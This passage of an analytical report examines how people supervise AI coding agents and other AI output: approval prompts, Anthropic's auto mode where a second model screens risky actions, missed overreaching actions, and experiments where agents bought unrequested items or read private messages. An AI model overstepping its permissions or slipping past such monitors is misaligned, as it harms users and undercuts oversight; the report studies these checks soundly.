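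Tessl also reports that the team's output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70, but Lopopolo's article gave the earlier figure as 3.5 per day. The daily figure is more plausible, because even seven engineers producing 3.5 a week each would have merged only about 540 in five months, far short of 1,500. The rise was probably about fourfold rather than twentyfold. At 70 a week, each engineer averages one pull request every 34 minutes of a 40-hour week.

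Lopopolo defends merging quickly because mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting takes up a lot of time. He adds that merging this quickly would be irresponsible for a team whose agents produced less, and he doesn't claim that the approach suits every codebase, since his team started from an empty one. His team also has some protection because merged changes don't reach users until a person approves a release. A company that sent every merged change straight to its payroll system would lack this protection.

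### What Anthropic's staff said about supervising Claude

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, used bands of 20 percentage points for answers to similar questions, so the 0–20% group probably includes people who felt they could delegate nothing.

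The engineers sensibly tended to give Claude work that was easy to check (low c in the checking rule) or that mattered little if it went wrong (low L), such as code they would soon throw away. Some also used Claude for subjects they didn't know well, as long as the task seemed simple. This is riskier, because someone who doesn't know a subject may misjudge which tasks are simple. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

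Supervising Claude takes coding skills, which people may lose if they leave the coding to Claude. Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision". An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the system works. If Claude takes her straight to the fault, she fixes it sooner but learns less. Woods raised a similar concern in 1985 about people who work with automated advisers.

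One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. A senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, and thought someone junior would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Some people occasionally solved a problem without Claude to maintain their skills.

Others weren't worried. One said their skills were definitely fading but would come back if needed. Another thought that concerns about getting rusty assume coding will one day go back to how it was. That answers the worry about writing code but not the worry about supervision, because someone who never writes code may still have to judge whether it is safe to use.

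These findings are self-reported, and Anthropic didn't test whether heavy users of Claude had become worse at finding errors. The survey wasn't anonymous, so staff may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's product, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some indication of which skills matter. It used AI classifiers to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from users in many occupations. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28–33% of the time when they seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people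 in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

This suggests that an accountant who knows exactly what a program should calculate may supervise Claude well without being a programmer. But verified success depended on evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or the user saying that the work was right, so a session could still count as a success if the accountant approved a program with a fault she hadn't noticed. The classifiers also judged expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude, so the study can't show how well people with different skills find errors.

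### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic has been producing much more code since the staff survey. According to its June article *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports newer figures from Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. From July to September, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

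The rise from eight to 45 may partly reflect a different way of counting. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much code reaches the finished product without human edits. The June article counted only merged lines and noted that some of the company's higher estimates included scripts and experiments. Such differences could explain why Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already put the figure at 90% in October 2025, as Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* reported. A few engineers running very large numbers of agents can also raise an average sharply.

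Even so, people probably can't read all this code the way they used to. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer produced 100 lines a day and a colleague read them in 20 minutes. Eight times as much code would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to read, and 45 times as much would take 15 hours. The larger amount would fit into an eight-hour day only if the original 100 lines had taken less than 11 minutes. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help, because each one would also produce 45 times as much code for someone else to read.

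Engineers may reasonably skip code that hardly matters, such as a short script for a one-off experiment. If they spent four hours a day reading at the old pace, they could still cover 27% of the lines. A lower error rate would help too. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human-written code, but equal quality doesn't make up for the volume. If reviewers caught the same share of errors as before, errors per line would have to fall by about 98% to keep the number of missed errors the same, and hurried reviewers would probably catch a smaller share.

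Anthropic acknowledged in June that human review had become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads proposed code changes before they can be merged. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

AI companies publish much more about how much code their models write than about the errors their reviewers miss, so Anthropic's test of an automated reviewer is useful evidence. The test used only bugs that had got past the checks in use at the time, and the automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of them. This doesn't show that it is better than a human reviewer, because the automated reviewer might miss other bugs that people would have caught. Anthropic also doesn't report how often it objected to sound code.

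### Do experienced users supervise less or differently?

People can also supervise an agent while it writes the code, by approving its actions one at a time or by watching and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how this changes as users gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that Claude does between one instruction and its next stop.)

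Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and users may lose little by giving up the approval prompts, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

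However, the two trends don't show that people are watching the sessions they approve automatically. For example, experienced users might interrupt 15% of turns when they approve actions by hand and none when approval is automatic. If 40% of turns were approved automatically, they would still interrupt 9% of turns overall, even though nobody was supervising the automatic sessions. Anthropic could settle this by reporting interruptions separately for the two kinds of session, but the published figures combine them.

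Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, while 17% were because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others happened because users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That would be fine if Claude rarely made serious mistakes in those turns, which the study didn't measure.

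Anthropic suggests other explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Interrupting only works if someone is watching and has time to act. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Some actions finish in a moment, and interrupting afterwards doesn't help if the action can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, are irreversible.

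On the most complex tasks, Claude also stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. This helps with problems Claude detects, but not when it is confidently wrong. A user who gets used to these questions may assume that all is well when Claude doesn't ask any.

The study shows that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether their approach works better. Finding out would require planting errors in ordinary sessions and comparing how many of them users catch in time under each method. The results might also differ outside software, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can often test code by running it, while checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one.

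### What the companies say engineers do

Lopopolo sums up his team's approach as "Humans steer. Agents execute." This matches the process he describes quite well. He also writes that people always "remain in the loop", which could suggest that somebody checks each change, but the process requires a person's approval only before a release and possibly for some plans.

Anthropic's filing describes its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Amodei said in 2025 that engineers could edit code, write the hardest 10% or supervise groups of models. These descriptions suggest people read a good deal of what Claude writes. The June article explains that an automated reviewer reads changes before they are merged, but doesn't specify how much of each change a person must read.

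A company that believes its staff are reading the code may put less effort into other safeguards. OpenAI's team at least knows that its tests, agents and release checks have to catch the errors. An Anthropic engineer whose company calls her a reviewer may feel responsible for code she had no time to read. One Anthropic employee interviewed in 2025 expected to end up "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

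Amodei also said that a company whose models write 90% of its code needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more. This is augmentation framing, and Anthropic has since hired thousands of people. But in the interviews two months before his statement, one employee said they felt they were coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job.

Other companies have mostly published overall figures for how much of their code AI writes. Google says AI generates 75% of its code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to Thubron in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. That figure is for Google as a whole, not its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models wrote or helped to write a share of its code similar to Anthropic's. These figures give no information about review, because a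 company could report 75% whether people read every AI-written line or none.

AI companies also use their models for other office work. Thubron reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said Claude can produce a monthly financial review for the company that is 90–95% complete. How much checking this saves depends on whether the remaining 5–10% is visibly missing or consists of errors hidden among finished figures.

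## What makes human review catch more errors?

Reviewers accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system if they commit to their own answer first. This remedy has some of the clearest recent evidence, but it can take nearly as long as doing the work without AI. Teaching people how automation misleads them has also helped, but just telling them to check has not. The evidence for planting errors for reviewers to find and protecting review time in offices comes mostly from experiments with other kinds of work.

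### Making someone answer for errors

Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference, and emphasising responsibility didn't make people check job candidates more thoroughly.

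The results may differ partly because people were accountable for different things. A manager who must explain every error in her budgets has a reason to look for errors, whereas one who must explain only late budgets has a reason to sign quickly. Accountability raises L in the checking rule, the loss she expects if an error gets through, but only if she thinks someone will find the error and trace it to her. In *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT study of how large companies use generative AI, Armstrong and Shah (2026) consider such tracing unlikely in many organisations, because people there tend to accept a colleague's analysis without checking it.

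Putting a manager's name on an AI system's budget takes almost no effort, but it may also achieve almost nothing. It matters only if someone audits a sample of her approvals. An employer that punishes only missed errors also gives her a reason to reject sound work, so the audit should count both kinds of mistake. Wiles and colleagues recommend making a person answerable for each AI agent, but they didn't test whether this would restore the responsibility that some managers had shifted to ALEX-3.

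### Judging before seeing the output

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) gave 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university descriptions of classroom situations. For each situation, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answers. Another group saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI.

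Yan deliberately made half of the 12 recommendations misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered answers in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the plan and the reason that an expert panel preferred. If 40% of the trainees who saw the recommendation first got such a question right, about 56% of those who answered first would. Answering first also cut the odds of fully copying the misleading recommendation by 60%.

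When the recommendation was good, answering first may have done slight harm. The odds of a right answer were 18% lower, which would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 77%. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall to 71%. With these illustrative figures, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in six. For a budget system that gets 2% of lines wrong, answering first might do more harm than good, unless a missed error does much more damage than an unnecessary correction.

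Estimating every line before opening the AI system's draft also takes a lot of work, because the manager more or less writes the budget herself. She could instead do this only for the lines that the system tends to get wrong, such as the staffing forecasts.

Judging first is one of several techniques that researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer. These techniques don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The three techniques tested failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

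People may also dislike the techniques that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues often found the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before reviewing each draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

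People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but they differed significantly only from people who answered the "what if" question, not from those who answered no question. According to the paper's abstract, though, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

A further analysis, which adjusts for the task and participants' traits, gives the opposite result. The question about assumptions lowers the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with no question. People also appear to do better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, which again contradicts the raw results. An accidental swap of right and wrong answers in the analysis would explain both reversals. If so, the question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback, which would be a good result for a technique that users found fairly undemanding.

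Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but those who answered both didn't review significantly better than any other group. A company that chose among these techniques by asking its staff would probably pick the most laborious one for no clear benefit.

### Explaining the AI's answer

An explanation helps reviewers if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem themselves, as it did when researchers drew the AI's proposed route on the maze. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. This makes sense if people used the solution to check the answer, because a complete solution gives them more to check.

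Other explanations can make people more likely to accept errors. In a tutoring experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants followed wrong suggestions more often when the AI added written reasoning. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Even experienced tutors went wrong 66% of the time when they saw only a wrong label from the AI, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

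*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate after seeing output from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not fully reverse this loss of accuracy. Romeo and Conti similarly conclude in their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. They think designers should use explanations to get people to verify the output, since greater effort in checking has reduced complacency.

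Another remedy is for the AI system to flag uncertain answers. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to rely on a wrong answer that begins with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing. This works only if the warnings match the system's errors. A budget system with no record that the department cancelled a licence would list the fee with no more warning than any other.

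### Training, warnings and a second reviewer

Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second flight experiment in the 1990s, with 144 students. The automated aid gave six wrong instructions that the students could have caught by looking at their gauges or map. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, while others learned that they must. A third group also learned about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the errors this causes, and how to prevent them.

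| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| How people over-rely on aids, and that they must check | 2.59 |

Telling students that they must check produced no significant improvement. Teaching them about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but they still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. The teaching didn't change how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce. The students flew straight after their training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a job.

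For half of the students, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction. This had no effect, perhaps because it didn't show students which instructions to doubt.

Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors either. Students working in pairs made about as many as students working alone, even though both were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second reviewer in an office would have other work. A company that adds a second reviewer could double its reviewing costs and catch few extra errors.

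More recent evidence also supports specific warnings. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, students who read that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than students who read nothing about its accuracy. Such a warning takes seconds to read, but the employer first has to measure the error rate, preferably for each kind of task.

### Planting errors and giving feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. When real errors are rare, reviewers seldom see one and may never learn about those they missed. An employer who plants an error can tell the reviewer immediately whether she caught it.

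The best evidence that practice helps comes from research on visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep looking properly for rare targets afterwards, when they got no feedback. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so it would probably also increase false alarms. Checking a budget also takes knowledge, and practice in spotting swapped digits won't teach a manager which licences her department has cancelled.

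Armstrong and Shah advise employers to introduce random errors and reward staff for vigilance, but they did not test this. The paper on sepsis care similarly recommends training clinicians in simulations where the AI is deliberately wrong.

The extra checking time depends on how many errors an employer plants. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten real errors, and reviewers catch four. The employer adds 40 flawed outputs, which take three minutes each to check, or two hours in total. If planting errors raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, reviewers catch two more real errors. At 120 minutes of rework per error, this saves four hours of rework in return for two hours of checking, before counting any extra false alarms. The employer must also remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or the test will add mistakes to the accounts.

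### Fewer but larger decisions

Reducing the number of approval prompts didn't make people more careful in an August 2026 experiment, even though fewer prompts should leave more attention for each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

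Some participants decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions, and they stopped 60% of the seven excessive ones. For others, an AI model let eight actions through and asked about the remaining ten, including all seven excessive ones. These participants had fewer prompts to read but stopped only 54% of the excessive actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people did worst after 50 or more prompts.

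A third group set rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they told the agent to go ahead, ask first, or never do it. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group stopped only 40% of the excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, this was 20 percentage points worse than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Including setup time, the rules saved about 13 seconds overall, which could be due to chance.

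Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 actions and 46% in the group with the AI model. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Ting Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended.

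A stricter default might have worked better. Both of the actions that read private information were excessive, and they accounted for 36 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the rules group. If the agent had refused to read private information by default and nobody had changed the setting, about a quarter of those excessive actions would have been prevented with no extra attention from users. In real use, this default would also block some legitimate requests.

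None of this evidence covers larger decisions, such as approving a whole plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, then ask only about risky actions and make mistakes easy to undo. It leaves testing these ideas to future studies. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show that they catch more errors in them. Reviewers can also miss a small mistake in a large decision. For example, a manager could approve a sensible plan for the budget without seeing the line with the licence.

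### Time, duties and words

Protecting time for review takes many staff hours. The manager who receives 72 documents a week would need 18 hours instead of six to spend 15 minutes on each. The experiments with countdown timers give only mixed support for protected time, and removing a timer from a short online task is different from reserving hours of staff time for review. An employer could test protected time by giving it to randomly chosen teams and comparing how many planted errors they and the other teams catch.

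Changing only the wording seems to help when the new wording gives reviewers information they can use. Describing common errors and stating an error rate both reduced mistakes, but ordering reviewers to verify and adding a "Verify" label did not. The words "AI employee" made no difference on average in the ALEX-3 experiment.

Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's output has stronger support than changing what they are told. But changes in procedure aren't always better, as the results for standing rules show, and none of these experiments compared a leader's message with a change in duties, defaults or time. Employers therefore have little reason to start with a new slogan, but they can't assume that any new procedure will work better than a well-informed warning.

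### How large companies arrange human checks

The MIT study describes what companies do in practice. Armstrong, Shah and their colleagues studied more than 20 large companies and met with a working group of more than 50 companies and other organisations. The executive summary refers to "more than fifty companies" because it combines the interviews and workshops. According to MIT Sloan, the interviews ran from 2023 to 2025 and included executives, managers and employees.

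The companies mostly used AI output as a draft. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, AI wrote replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb wanted AI to draft parts of its applications for drug approval, with a specialist still responsible for judging those drafts. The investment firm MFS planned a similar arrangement for proposals to new clients.

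Several companies reserved human attention for harder cases by having AI answer routine questions from staff and pass complex ones to the human resources department. As with Codex at OpenAI, people may never see a hard case that the AI treats as routine.

One technology company (Zeta in the study) used an AI system to sort customers' questions into categories, and older software then sent a fixed reply for each category. The company did this because it couldn't predict exactly what the AI would write. Staff could check the small set of replies in advance instead of reading a new one each time, though a customer could still get the wrong reply.

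Armstrong and Shah argue that checking often takes as much expertise as the original work. A novice couldn't safely use AI to assemble a drug application, because he wouldn't know which parts were wrong. An experienced doctor can review an AI-written note quickly because she knows what a proper note looks like. So a company that saves money by giving review to junior staff may lose much of the benefit of that review.

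The study doesn't report how many errors these checks caught. Companies first judged their AI projects by how many employees used them, and later by measures such as time saved. The participants were mainly large, established firms, and Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the research. The study is useful evidence that companies commonly ask staff to review drafts, but it can't show how well staff review them.

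### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These rules usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary budget assistant.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

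These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Knowing about automation bias only partly protects against it. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about it, but they still followed many and missed just as many unannounced events. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 goes further and generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This is stricter than the arrangement Skitka tested, in which pairs worked side by side and could rely on each other.

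Romeo and Conti note that the legal scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue the Act doesn't deal adequately with automation bias. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* explains the scholars' concern that the law separates automated decisions from human ones, even though a person who formally makes a decision may in practice be following the machine.

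Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a more basic criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that these policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests they can't do so reliably. Oversight rules could then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person assigned to check it. The experiments only partly support Green. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but the dermatology physicians kept their correct answer in nearly two-thirds of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

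One reply is that the law can require evidence that oversight works. Green himself proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show that research supports their plans for overseeing it. To test its oversight, an employer that screens job applicants with AI could plant 100 unjustified rejections among the system's recommendations and count how many its staff overturn. If they overturn 60, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A regulator would still have to decide what rate is acceptable and how many sound recommendations staff may wrongly reject. It would also need to keep the timing of the test secret, since staff who know when they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

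## When is it better to drop human review?

Dropping human review can reduce errors as well as save time, because reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the budget system gets 2% of 1,000 lines wrong. A manager who catches 40% of the errors fixes eight lines. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct lines, she adds about ten errors, and the reviewed budget has slightly more errors than the draft. At three minutes a line, the review takes her 50 hours.

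### When reviewers make good output worse

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people guided by a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. If they had copied the model, they would have been right about 89% of the time. They had information about the model's accuracy and confidence, so not knowing how good it was doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

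Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The result depended on which was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review will make results worse on more tasks as AI improves. But the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, and reviewing a budget has elements of both kinds of task.

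People with AI still usually did better than people without it, so these results count against human review, not against using AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with an AI system diagnosed cases with 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they improved on its answers.

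Review can also give false assurance. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI system that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. Physicians who later examined 1,469 records found that the system had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them. The final documentation included 67 of those recommendations, so the clinicians had kept out only about four in ten. The system also fully removed a risk from the clinicians' own first notes in 118 cases, so it may well have helped overall. But if a health ministry knew only that a clinician approved every record, it might think the patients were much better protected than they were. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how companies use labels such as "human in the loop" to make a product look safe without disclosing its drawbacks, a practice it names by analogy with greenwashing.

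### Radiologists and an AI's estimates

The most detailed evidence for taking people out of some decisions comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. For some patients, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of each condition, for others the clinical history, and for others both. The researchers scored the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

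The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. Yet seeing the AI's estimates didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. It also slowed them down by 4%.

The average conceals two opposite effects. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined evidence:

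log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

"AI's evidence" here is the factor by which the AI's estimate would change the odds if it were entirely separate from what the radiologist had seen. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 50%, and the AI has separate evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. She should end up at 90%, but with a weight of 0.26 she reaches only 64%, which is undertrust. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, and only 16% of them said in a closing survey that it was inaccurate, yet the radiologists gave it less than a third of the weight they gave themselves.

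The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had just read. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, and a faint shadow leads both a radiologist and the AI to put one patient's chance at 30%. If the AI detected only the shadow, its estimate adds no new information, and the radiologist should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, she takes the AI's estimate as further evidence of the condition. She therefore counts the shadow twice and moves up to about 40%. If she gave both estimates full weight, she would reach 62%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make this second mistake worse.

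Both mistakes disappear if only one of them decides each case. In this invented example, the AI is confident about 60 of 100 X-rays and unsure about the other 40:

| Correct diagnoses | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 X-rays where the AI is confident | 57 | 48 | 53 |
| 40 X-rays where the AI is unsure | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| All 100 | 81 | 77 | 80 |

If the AI reads the first 60 X-rays and a radiologist who doesn't see its estimates reads only the other 40, together they make 86 correct diagnoses, more than in any single column.

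Agarwal and colleagues also conclude from their data that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. For one common finding, they calculated how best to divide the cases if a radiologist's reading costs $10. When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. When it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's estimates. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything, dividing cases this way would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient.

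The conclusion depends on the radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The researchers find that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so good training could reverse the advice. The AI was an image classifier first published in 2019 that gave only probabilities, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. A manager can check a line in an AI-drafted budget against last year's accounts, for example, whereas a radiologist can't do much to check a figure of "30%" given on its own.

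*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) shows that human review is not always worth dropping when an AI outperforms unassisted people. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers had to check whether each case met a list of requirements. The AI alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using the AI generally did better than either. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some.

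Passing the AI's unsure cases to people also has a weakness, because AI help may do least for them when the AI is wrong, which is when they need it most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions sent to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only five points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

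### Automated approval at Anthropic

Anthropic has replaced human approval with an automated check in most Claude Code sessions. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default in current versions of the command-line tool and the VS Code editor extension. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews Claude's riskier actions in place of the user and is meant to block those that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

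Anthropic cites the test in which 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It also cites its comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. An AI model scored the severity from 0 to 10, and the gap appeared at every level the company tested.

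Nobody randomly assigned these sessions to manual or automated approval, and looking only at flagged sessions can distort the comparison further. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and six contained serious harm, the rate among flagged sessions would be 6%. If they flagged 300 automated sessions and seven contained serious harm, the rate would be just over 2%, even though more automated sessions contained serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged. The grading could also favour automated approval, since a grading model with the same blind spots as the automated check would miss some of the harm the check had let through.

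In the March test, the check missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so it interrupts people far less than a prompt for every action would. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who really examines every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

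The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation also suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This advice puts people where a mistake would do the most damage, but it helps only if they review much better than the testers did. They might, because people who see prompts only during sensitive work have fewer prompts to tire them. Unfamiliar code is harder to review because that is where users know least about what a safe command looks like.

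Removing one check can also leave more work for the next. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although busy teams may have been keener to adopt it. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, engineers review the finished pull requests. If the number of pull requests rises by 25% and reviewing hours stay the same, engineers have a fifth less time for each one.

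### Blind spots, blame and skill

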